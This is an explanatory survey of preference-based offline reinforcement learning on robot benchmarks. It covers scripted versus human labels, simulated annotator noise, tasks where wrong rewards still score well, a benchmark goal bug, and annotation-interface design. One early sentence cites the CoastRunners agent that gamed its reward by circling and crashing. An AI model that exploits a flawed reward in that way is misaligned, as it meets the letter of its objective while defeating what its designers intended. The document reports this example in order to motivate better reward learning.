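# Real human preference labels for offline and robotic reinforcement learning benchmarks

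## Preference labels, offline benchmarks and the scripted teacher

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, from comparisons between examples of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's policy takes in the current state (joint angles, speeds, the position of an object) at each step and picks an action, and a reward function returns a number. Training changes the policy to increase the sum of these numbers, called the return. Somebody has to write the reward function, and small errors in it can have odd results. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent collected the most reward by spinning in a circle while on fire and crashing into other boats. Preference-based methods replace the hand-written function with a learned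 one. A person watches from a few dozen to several thousand pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network then learns a reward function that fits these choices.

In much of the published research, however, a program computed the answers from the benchmark's reward function, and no person watched any clips. Since about 2023, several groups have asked people the same kind of question on the same standard tasks, and researchers can use the results to check what they had concluded from the computed answers.

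### From comparisons to a policy

Most of that work is offline. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, with no access to the environment. The dataset typically contains about a million steps, and a simulator is used at the end to test the finished policy. This setup suits human labelling because the recorded behaviour stays the same, so one set of labels can serve many experiments. In the online setting, which *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) contrasts with the offline one, the agent keeps producing new behaviour during training, so every new experiment needs people available to judge it as it appears.

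The offline pipeline runs as follows:

1. Researchers cut short stretches of behaviour, called segments, out of the dataset and pair them. Each pair is a query.
2. An annotator watches the two segments as clips of a few seconds and gives a preference label: first better, second better, or equal.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. In its simplest form it takes one state and one action and returns one number.
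4. The reward model scores every step of the dataset, and these scores take the place of the reward.
5. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled dataset, and the researchers run that policy in the simulator.

In step 4, the reward model has to generalise to behaviour that no annotator saw, because a thousand queries with 50-step segments cover at most a tenth of a million-step dataset. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) followed this pipeline with labels from people, and also proposed a transformer reward model that takes earlier steps into account when scoring each step.

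Step 3 needs a link between scores for single steps and a judgement about whole segments. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the score that the reward model gives to the state and action at step $t$. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the second segment is

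$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the second segment, 0 if the first, and 0.5 for a tie. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled queries:

$$L = -\left[(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\right]$$

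Suppose the segments are three steps long. The reward model assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 to the steps of the first segment, a sum of 0.8, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 to those of the second, a sum of 1.8. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the second segment is $e^{1.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{1.8})$, or about 0.73. If the annotator prefers the second, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the annotator prefers the first, the loss is about 1.31. For a tie, the loss is 0.81, and training can lower this only to 0.69, by making the two sums equal.

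The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two sums is $P - y$. In the example, training on a label that agrees with the model widens the gap, with a slope of magnitude 0.27, while training on a label that contradicts it narrows the gap, with a slope of magnitude 0.73. If the model already ranks the pair correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a correction nearly three times as large as a correct label does.

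The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the result as long as the segments have equal length. It also assumes that annotators judge a clip by adding up the merits of its moments, each with the same weight. Kim and colleagues doubted that people do this, because a person may remember one striking moment and forget the rest.

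The offline algorithms in step 5 all address one difficulty. An algorithm that never acts cannot find out that it has overrated an action missing from the data, and Fu and colleagues note that standard methods can produce diverging value estimates even on recordings of an expert. Three algorithms recur in this literature:

- IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values only from recorded actions, then imitates those actions with extra weight on the ones that turned out better than expected.
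- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the estimated value of actions that the dataset does not contain.
- TD3+BC trains a policy to choose high-value actions and penalises it for straying from the recorded ones.

The choice among the three algorithms can greatly affect the results. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) ran all three with the true reward on datasets of a simulated hand hammering a nail. On a scale where 100 is expert level, IQL averaged 57.5, TD3+BC 37.1 and CQL 0.3. Differences that large could easily hide an effect of the labels, so a comparison of human and computed labels needs to use the same algorithm for both.

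### The benchmark tasks

D4RL, the collection that Fu and colleagues released in 2020, is still the default offline benchmark according to Younis and colleagues, although the software beneath it no longer has maintainers. Four of its task families come up repeatedly:

- The locomotion tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) ask simple simulated bodies to run forward, and their data come from policies at various stages of training, under names such as "medium-replay" and "medium-expert".
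- AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.
- Adroit uses a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, which has to hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball; its smallest datasets hold just 25 human demonstrations per task.
- Kitchen has a robot arm operate household objects, with a target of four subtasks: microwave, kettle, light switch and sliding cabinet.

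*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) introduced Robomimic, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm. Its multi-human datasets combine demonstrations from six operators of differing skill, with 300 demonstrations for each of the three tasks that *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) lists: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg.

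*Meta-World* (2019) offers 50 simulated manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) covers continuous control, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs, with rewards in a common format. Both are collections of environments, so researchers have to record or find a dataset before using them offline. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that numerous undocumented changes to Meta-World since its release prevent fair comparison between papers.

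Results on D4RL usually appear as normalised scores,

$$100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the policy's return, so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The number depends on who the expert was. In the newer locomotion datasets that Younis and colleagues distribute, the expert's return is 1.34 times that of D4RL's reference expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 there is therefore a higher return than a score of 100 in a paper from 2023.

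### The scripted teacher

Every one of these tasks has a hand-written reward function, the task reward, and with it a cheap substitute for the annotator. A scripted teacher is a program that adds up the task reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as better:

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sum_t r(s_t^0, a_t^0) > \sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

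Here $r$, without the hat, is the task reward itself.

The scripted teacher took over because it is free, answers at once, and gives the same answer every time, so two groups can compare algorithms on identical labels. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) called real human input ideal but prohibitive for testing candidate algorithms quickly. Their settings for Meta-World go up to 20,000 queries in a single training run. In Muslimani and Taylor's laboratory study, volunteers had a budget of 40 or 48 preferences for a session of 1 to 1.5 hours. At that pace, one long Meta-World run would take hundreds of sessions, and a fair comparison of algorithms needs many runs.

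Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, want synthetic labels in any serious evaluation because they make comparison cheap and systematic. They object to relying on them alone, because people get tired or distracted, misread the task, and disagree with one another and with themselves. The practical applications of preference learning are also tasks for which nobody has the good reward function that a scripted teacher needs.

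The set-up is also circular, because the task reward generates the labels and then grades the policy trained on them. The experiment therefore cannot test what happens when annotators want something that the task reward leaves out. The scripted teacher also adds up rewards step by step with equal weights, which is exactly what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that annotators do. When a simple reward model is tested on scripted labels, its main assumption holds by construction. Good results there show that the learning procedure works, but they provide little evidence about whether the assumption fits people.

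### B-Pref: adding errors to the program

The obvious objection to the scripted teacher is that people make mistakes, and B-Pref was the field's first systematic answer to it. Lee and colleagues kept the program and the task reward, and added five kinds of error. In the general version the program draws its label from

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

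where $H$ is the length of the segment, $\beta$ sets how reliably the larger sum wins, and $\gamma$ sets how far the early steps count. An infinitely large $\beta$ together with $\gamma = 1$ gives back the error-free teacher; $\beta = 0$ gives coin flips.

| Simulated error | What the program does | Setting in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Draws the label from the formula instead of always picking the larger sum | $\beta = 1$ |
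| Short-sightedness | Gives later steps more weight than earlier ones | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistakes | Flips the finished label with a fixed probability | 10% |
| Skipped queries | Discards the query if both segments fall below a threshold | 10% of what the current policy earns, on average, over a segment's length |
| Ties | Answers "equal" if the two sums differ by less than a threshold | Same threshold |

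Some of these settings affect the labels more than their values suggest. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 50-step segment, the length that Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks, the last seven steps carry more than half of the total weight and the first step almost none. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks the higher-reward segment only 73% of the time when the two total rewards differ by 1, as in the worked example above.

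Lee and colleagues tested two online algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with one type of teacher error switched on at a time. They used two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE starts with a phase of free exploration so that the first queries show varied behaviour, and it rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. PrefPPO is their reimplementation of an influential 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Ties and skipped queries did little harm, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they improved results compared with perfect labels. Both algorithms often performed poorly under random choice and under 10% mistakes. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the model on slightly less certain labels, brought only marginal gains.

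B-Pref established that an algorithm can perform well with perfect labels and poorly with noisy ones. That finding still holds, but the benchmark is much more limited as a model of people. Lee and colleagues conceded that no single error in the set may match real behaviour, though users can combine them. A more serious limit is that every simulated annotator still judges by the task reward and only applies it imperfectly. A 10% flip rate affects obvious pairs as often as close ones, and such errors average out with enough labels. None of the five errors represents someone who finds a fast but lurching gait ugly. That person will depart from the task reward in the same direction on every query, so collecting more of their labels will reinforce the difference.

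### How often researchers asked people

Muslimani and Taylor measured how common the habit is. They searched Google for "preference learning", "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and "preference based reinforcement learning", and reviewed the papers that cite two popular early works. They included conference, journal and workshop papers, and excluded papers available only as preprints, purely theoretical papers, and all work on large language models or other foundation models. The last exclusion is significant because preference learning is best known for its use in language models. The result therefore describes only research on control, robotics and games.

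The survey covers 45 studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm with human participants other than the authors, with 22 entries marked yes and 23 marked no in the published list. One 2023 paper appears under both headings, so the true share is 21 or 22 out of 44. Of the studies with participants, 41% included people who were not experts, and none gave adequate information on who the participants were. The groups were mostly small, with a median of 19 people and a range of 4 to 143 among the 18 entries that give a number.

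PEBBLE and the three later algorithms that Muslimani and Taylor chose as their baselines (RUNE, SURF and MRN) all come from papers on the "no" side of the list, as does B-Pref. On this count, the methods that other researchers build on and try to beat became established without outside annotators. However, the list is not exhaustive. It omits Preference Transformer and Uni-RLHF, a larger project to collect human labels, which are the two sources of human-labelled control data that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) single out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

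Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 participants and two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Their method, which first teaches the reward model that random behaviour deserves a low score, beat PEBBLE with human labels, as it had with scripted ones. On the cart task, it did about equally well with human and scripted labels. These results are encouraging, but they chose the tasks because a few dozen preferences are enough to solve them, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning.

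Practice has changed somewhat since then. Kharyal and colleagues, in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, added a human study on two tasks but still made their main comparisons with simulated feedback. This design is reasonable only if results with a scripted teacher predict results with people on the tasks the human study did not cover.

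## Choosing benchmark tasks on which labels can make a difference

Labels influence a policy only through the reward, so a task can separate good labels from bad ones only if the reward affects the finished policy. On many offline tasks, the reward barely affects it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on D4RL's hopper-medium data after flipping the sign of every reward. The flipped reward penalised the one-legged robot for moving forward and for every step it stayed upright. Policies trained with the ATAC algorithm still averaged a normalised score of 91.5, compared with 84.8 under the correct reward. If the flipped reward had been learned from annotators who misread the instructions and always chose the worse clip, this score would have made their labels look excellent.

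### The degradation test

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had already looked for tasks with this problem. They took 17 D4RL datasets and trained policies on each with the true reward, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. Their published figures come from AWR (advantage-weighted regression), which, like IQL, imitates recorded actions with extra weight on the better ones. They then computed how much of the return disappears when the best trivial alternative replaces the true reward:

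$$D = 100 \times \frac{\max\left(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\ 0\right)}{|J_{\text{true}}|}$$

Each $J$ is a return measured with the true reward, and $J_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a policy that acts at random. A task passes the test if $D$ exceeds 25%. The journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), changed the denominator to $J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})$ and lowered the threshold to 20%. The returns and the selected tasks stayed the same.

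| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss (2021) | Loss (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 66.7% | 86.3% |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 45.9% | 87.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 27.0% | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 539.1% | 20.0% |
| Kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
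| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% | 0% |

The tasks in the first five rows passed. In Maze2D, a ball must reach a fixed target, and the data come from trips between random points in the maze. Flow-merge simulates motorway traffic. The other 12 datasets failed: all five for Hopper, the remaining four for HalfCheetah, Kitchen-mixed, Kitchen-partial and a second traffic task. Shin and colleagues concluded that the reward matters most when the data are random or come from many tasks, and least when an expert produced them.

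The evidence for two of the five passes is weak. HalfCheetah-random lost 539% under the first formula only because its true-reward return is close to zero. Under the second formula, the printed returns give a loss of 19.98%, just below the threshold. The Kitchen returns are so small that rounding makes them hard to compare. The table also lists a 16.7% loss for Kitchen-mixed, which contradicts the formula because the average reward did better there than the true reward (0.5 against 0.3). The evidence for the two mazes and Flow-merge is much clearer.

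The journal version reports results for learned rewards on hopper-medium, a failed task, and on Maze2D-medium, using scripted labels and five ways of choosing queries. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward 100. On hopper-medium, the five learned rewards scored between 89 and 94, while the constant reward in the table above scores about 104 when converted to the same scale. On Maze2D-medium, the learned rewards scored between 44 and 86, and both trivial rewards did worse than the random policy. Only the Maze2D-medium scores are evidence of the quality of the learned rewards, since a constant reward does better than all five on hopper-medium.

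Shin and colleagues also tried Maze2D-medium with labels from six recruited participants. Their best variant reached a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward and about 30 to 35 with the trivial rewards. The study was tiny, but the policy could not have reached that return unless the labels carried real information about the task.

### Why wrong rewards can work

Some algorithms, such as AWR and IQL, imitate the dataset when every reward is zero, because no action turns out better than any other and all actions get the same weight. Imitation gives a good policy if the dataset records good behaviour.

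Imitation can't explain the score of 91.5 with flipped rewards on Hopper, though. The recorded behaviour in hopper-medium scores only 44.3, and plain imitation scores 53.3. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of pessimism in the algorithm and a helpful bias in the data.

The pessimism is the caution about unrecorded actions that offline algorithms have built in. Over a whole episode it makes a policy avoid any path that leads out of the recorded data, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

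$$\max_\pi\ J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset carries, right or wrong, and $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of that reward under policy $\pi$. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state and action that the data do not contain and 0 otherwise, so the constraint says that the policy must never leave the data. If every policy that satisfies the constraint also does well on the real task, the choice of $\tilde r$ hardly matters.

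The bias comes from how people collect data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes are those in which it stayed up and kept moving. In hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. A policy trained to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore has to imitate the best episodes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Episodes that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm learned to reach the key even when the rewards were zero, random or flipped, but plain imitation failed.

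HalfCheetah lacks this bias because the robot cannot fall and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever its quality. Wrong rewards generally did no better than imitation on this task, except on expert data, where imitation is already enough. Wrong rewards also work less well when the data are varied, because a policy can then stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad.

These experiments covered five algorithms, 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks, with about 16,000 trained agents, so the effect is not specific to one setting. But the experiments somewhat overstate how well wrong rewards work. Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each reward and picked the settings with the best true score, which is impossible without the true reward. They also ended Meta-World episodes on success, whereas the original environment runs every episode for 500 steps. They note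 that data collected in the original way generally lack the helpful bias.

Tasks that can end early pose another problem for learned rewards. On Hopper, a positive constant reward is informative because a robot that stays up longer collects more of it. This probably explains why AWR did better on hopper-medium with the average reward than with zero reward (1192.8 against 963.6). The Bradley-Terry formula does not determine this constant, so a reward model that learned nothing from its labels could still train a robot to stay upright if it happened to give every step a positive score.

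### Tasks on which no reward helps

A small loss in the degradation test can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. With the true reward, AWR earned a return of 4096 on HalfCheetah's medium data but only 468 on its expert data. The expert dataset counts as insensitive to reward, but the policy was poor in every condition, so good labels would have gone undetected.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared the task reward with four learned rewards, one for each pairing of crowd or scripted labels with a Markovian or transformer reward model. On hammer-cloned, one of the Adroit hand datasets, IQL scored 1.50 with the task reward and 0.67, 0.70, 0.73 and 1.87 with the learned ones. All five policies fail to hammer the nail, and the differences among their scores fall within the variation between runs. With TD3+BC on the two large AntMaze datasets, nine of the ten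 scores are 0.00 and the other is 0.07.

Rows like these can mislead in two ways. A reader who sees crowd labels match the task reward on hammer-cloned may count that as a success for crowd labels. Including these rows in averages also brings the averages for good and bad labels closer together. Of the nine Adroit datasets in the IQL average, four have no score above 7 under any reward. For TD3+BC on AntMaze, four of the six datasets have no score above 3.4, so the average depends almost entirely on the two smallest mazes.

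Scores also cluster at the top. On walker2d-medium-expert, all five of Yuan and colleagues' IQL scores lie between 109 and 112. These scores are not strong evidence for the labels, because Li and colleagues got 103.0 on the same dataset with plain imitation.

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, chose tasks for a study with human labels partly on these grounds. They kept only the pen task from Adroit because standard offline algorithms do badly on the others even with the true reward. They used Kitchen-partial and Kitchen-mixed but dropped Kitchen-complete, because its recordings are all successful and nearly identical in quality. This is the opposite of the choice implied by the degradation test. Their argument seems more reliable than the test, given the rounding problem in the Kitchen figures, though they did not report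 a constant-reward run to confirm it.

### The AntMaze goal bug

An and colleagues left out AntMaze because of an error in D4RL's code. Each episode in the recorded data has a randomly chosen goal. The environment that tests the finished policy was supposed to choose goals randomly too, but it uses the same one in every episode. The data therefore favour a policy that sweeps quickly through all the possible goals, whereas the test favours one that heads straight for the fixed goal.

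When An and colleagues corrected the environment so that goals varied as in the data, the scores collapsed:

| Dataset | IQL, original | IQL, corrected | CQL, original | CQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 62.0 | 1.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 |
| medium-diverse | 66.2 | 1.8 | 24.4 | 3.1 |
| large-play | 59.8 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| large-diverse | 55.2 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Published AntMaze scores from the original environment can still be compared with one another, because every method was tested on the same fixed goal. But they are weak evidence that a method can solve the task represented in its data. The task-reward baseline is also hard to interpret, because the dataset includes rewards for reaching many goals, only one of which counts in the test.

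On AntMaze large-play, Yuan and colleagues report 49.9 for IQL with crowd labels and a Markovian reward model, and 42.0 with the task reward. The crowd labels may well have helped on this test, but the result does not show that they describe the task better than a correct reward would. If annotators favoured progress towards the fixed goal, their labels could produce a higher score than the dataset's reward simply because their target matched the test. Anyone collecting AntMaze labels should therefore decide which goal annotators will judge by, then use the same goal in the test.

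### A check to run before paying annotators

All of these problems are detectable without a single label. For each candidate task, researchers can train the algorithm they intend to use with the task reward and with a constant reward, and train a plain imitation policy on the same data. The task is worth labelling if the task reward gives a good policy and the other two do clearly worse. Li and colleagues' IQL results allow a rough version of this check, with zero as the constant:

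| Dataset | Task reward | Zero reward | Plain imitation | Gap to the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 109.2 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 57.7 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 38.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 61.0 | 16.5 | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 94.8 | 56.5 | 67.9 | 26.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 50.0 | 39.3 | 42.2 | 7.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 43.7 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 7.6 |
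| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.0 | 106.2 | 103.0 | 4.8 |
| hopper-medium | 57.4 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 4.1 |

Labels can make a difference on the tasks in the top four rows. In the bottom four, a label set that lost half of the useful information might lower the score by only two to four points. Whether the gap is wide enough depends on the variation between runs, which can be large with learned rewards. An and colleagues found a standard deviation of 25.8 points over five runs on hopper-medium-replay when IQL used a reward learned from human labels.

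The check has to use the intended algorithm, as the same dataset shows. It failed the degradation test with AWR, which did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one, but here IQL gains 34 points over imitation. The Hopper and Walker2d rows call for some caution because Li and colleagues removed the recorded moments of falling for the zero-reward runs. That change alone cut IQL's score on hopper-medium-replay from 61.0 to 6.1 with the true reward, so imitation is the safer comparison in those rows. On any task that can end early, it makes sense to try a positive constant reward as well as zero, and to leave the falls in the data.

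The compute required is modest. Li and colleagues report about 5.5 hours per run on a cloud machine, so four conditions with five runs each would take around 110 machine-hours per task.

Some researchers have responded by changing the data. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite because training with wrong rewards can still produce good scores on D4RL. They also ran an experiment with human labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) likewise evaluates mainly on the Control Suite to avoid the survival instinct, using data from undirected exploration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to the full check by reporting IQL's score with the true reward and with zero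 reward for every offline task. On most tasks, the scores with learned rewards fall between these two.

These two 2026 papers propose learning methods, and it is less clear that groups collecting or reusing human labels have adopted the check. Yuan and colleagues' main D4RL results do not include a constant-reward or imitation baseline. *LEASE* (2024), which came out after the warnings from Shin and Li, still used existing human labels on D4RL's locomotion tasks. Reusing labels saves money but limits researchers to tasks somebody else chose.

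## Showing clips and instructing annotators

After choosing a suitable task, researchers have to turn recorded joint angles into clips that a person can judge. They decide which pairs of clips to show, how long the clips run, which rules annotators follow and which answers they can give. Researchers cannot learn how these decisions affect the results from experiments with scripted labels, because those labels come directly from the reward.

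### The Uni-RLHF platform

Uni-RLHF, the project in which Yuan and colleagues collected their crowd labels, includes a web platform that covers the whole process:

1. A dataset interface loads recorded behaviour. To add a new dataset, a researcher writes three functions: one loads the data, one draws segments and one renders them as video.
2. A query sampler picks the pairs.
3. A web page shows the two clips with a description of the task and a way to answer.
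4. A translator turns the answer into a standard label: (1, 0) if the first clip is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The second number is the $y$ of the loss function.
5. A shared database matches labels to queries, so many annotators can work at once without getting in each other's way.

The platform also works online, with people labelling while the agent trains. In one demonstration, a simulated walker learned to do repeated front flips from 200 human labels. It is hard to write a reward for this behaviour.

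The translator handles five types of feedback:

- Comparative: the annotator picks the better of two clips or calls them equal.
- Attribute: the annotator compares two clips separately on each of several qualities, such as speed, stride and torso height.
- Evaluative: the annotator rates a single clip, for example as good, average or bad.
- Visual: the annotator marks the objects in the image that matter for the task.
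- Keypoint: the annotator marks the moments in a clip that matter most.

Yuan and colleagues tested only comparisons at large scale. They tried attribute feedback on one simulated walker and keypoint feedback on two mazes, and published no results for ratings or marked objects. The keypoint result looks promising, since TD3BC's score on Maze2D-medium rose from 59.5 to 131.7 when the policy also received predicted keypoints as subgoals. However, that result comes from three runs, with standard deviations above 30. So although the software supports five types of feedback, almost all the evidence that people's labels can train good policies on these benchmarks comes from comparisons.

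In 2023, Metz and colleagues released a similar tool, RLHF-Blender, a configurable interface for studying different types of human feedback. When both tools were new, Yuan and colleagues, who built the rival Uni-RLHF, objected that RLHF-Blender did not extend easily to more environments and that no user study had evaluated it. Unlike RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF came at the time with a large set of labels collected through it.

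### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest sampler picks pairs at random, as Kim and colleagues did for all their offline tasks. In a large dataset, labels on most random pairs may improve the reward model little, so other samplers select pairs whose labels should be more informative. Estimating this requires one or more preliminary reward models.

A disagreement sampler trains several reward models on the labels collected so far and picks the queries on which their predictions differ most. An entropy sampler picks the queries for which the predicted probability of preferring either clip is closest to 0.5. These criteria can select different queries. Suppose three reward models all predict a probability of 0.5 that the annotator will prefer the second clip in one query, but predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, so an entropy sampler that uses the average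 ranks the two queries equally. The variance is zero for the first query and about 0.11 for the second, so a disagreement sampler picks the second. The first query may show two clips of about the same quality, in which case the annotator will struggle to choose and the answer will add little.

Yuan and colleagues compared the samplers with 100 new crowd labels for each. The disagreement sampler started with 20 random pairs, then added 40 high-variance pairs in each of two rounds. They trained a Markovian reward model on each set of labels and a policy with IQL, using three seeds:

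| Sampler | hopper-medium-replay | AntMaze medium-diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 46.95 ± 11.91 |
| Disagreement | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 64.43 ± 6.57 |
| Entropy | 44.53 ± 6.83 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |

The AntMaze column is unreliable. Its random-sampler entry has the same score and standard deviation that Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for CQL with their full set of crowd labels on the same dataset. The entropy entry is identical to their IQL score with the full set. Both entries were most likely copied by mistake, and without them the disagreement sampler can't be compared with anything.

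On Hopper, however, the disagreement sampler's 20-point lead is well outside the variation between runs, while entropy sampling gained almost nothing. This is only one dataset, and the three seeds probably reuse the same 100 labels, so the spread would not include chance differences in which pairs were sampled. More labels also helped a great deal. The same reward model and algorithm scored 87.1 with the full set of 2,000.

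Disagreement sampling has drawbacks that matter more when people, rather than a program, provide the labels. Annotators have to wait while the reward models retrain between rounds. The pairs are also selected to suit those models, and may be less informative for a different kind of reward model. Random pairs are therefore safer for labels that other groups will reuse, even if they are less efficient.

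### Clip length and speed

A clip's length in seconds is the number of steps divided by the frame rate, so a segment of 200 steps shown at 50 frames a second lasts 4 seconds.

| Source and tasks | Steps | Frames per second | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, locomotion and AntMaze | 200 | 50 | 4.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Adroit hand and driving | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Atari games | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
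| Kim and colleagues, all offline tasks | 100 | about 33 | 3.0 |

Longer clips show more of what a movement leads to, but they make each label harder to learn from. A label on a pair of 200-step segments is a single answer about 400 steps, and the reward model has to infer which steps caused it. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that many ways of dividing credit among the steps explain the same label equally well. They also favour short segments because people's preferences over long stretches of behaviour are hard to collect reliably. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than test it, since their labels come from a program.

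Playback speed can differ from the speed of the simulated events. In the driving tasks, each step represents 0.1 seconds, so a 50-step segment covers 5 seconds of driving but plays in 3.3 seconds, one and a half times the simulated speed. The speedup affects both clips in a pair equally, so it should not bias the comparison directly, but it gives annotators less time to notice a brief mistake.

Clip length also allows a check on reported labelling times. Kim and colleagues report no more than 10 minutes of human time for most of their tasks, including some with 500 queries. That leaves at most 1.2 seconds per query, less than half the length of a clip. Either the annotators did not watch the clips to the end at normal speed or the figure is wrong. Clip length is a better basis for planning a similar study. Watching 500 pairs of 3-second clips takes at least 25 minutes when the two clips play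 side by side, not counting time to think.

### What annotators cannot see

A reward model receives the exact state and action at every step, while the annotator sees only the rendered body. The task reward on Hopper and Walker2d combines forward speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for energy use, which depends on the size of the actions. Viewers can see speed and falls but not how much force the motors apply, and two gaits that look alike may differ in energy use.

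Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both told annotators that the robot should use as little energy as possible, but neither group explained how to judge this from a video. Their detailed rules mention only steadiness and distance. The labels probably contain little information about energy, except where a wasteful movement also looks odd. A scripted teacher, by contrast, accounts for the energy penalty on every query.

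The driving rubric has a similar problem. On straight roads, a speed difference of more than 3 metres per second decides the comparison, and annotators may answer "equal" if the difference is below 0.2 metres per second and the cars spent about the same time in the target lane. Over a 5-second segment, 0.2 metres per second amounts to one metre, which is hard to judge by eye when the cars travel about 60 metres. The rules also don't cover every case. If both cars stay in the correct lane and one is 1 metre per second faster, no rule makes either car better, but the difference is too large for a tie. Annotators then have to use their own judgement and may give different answers.

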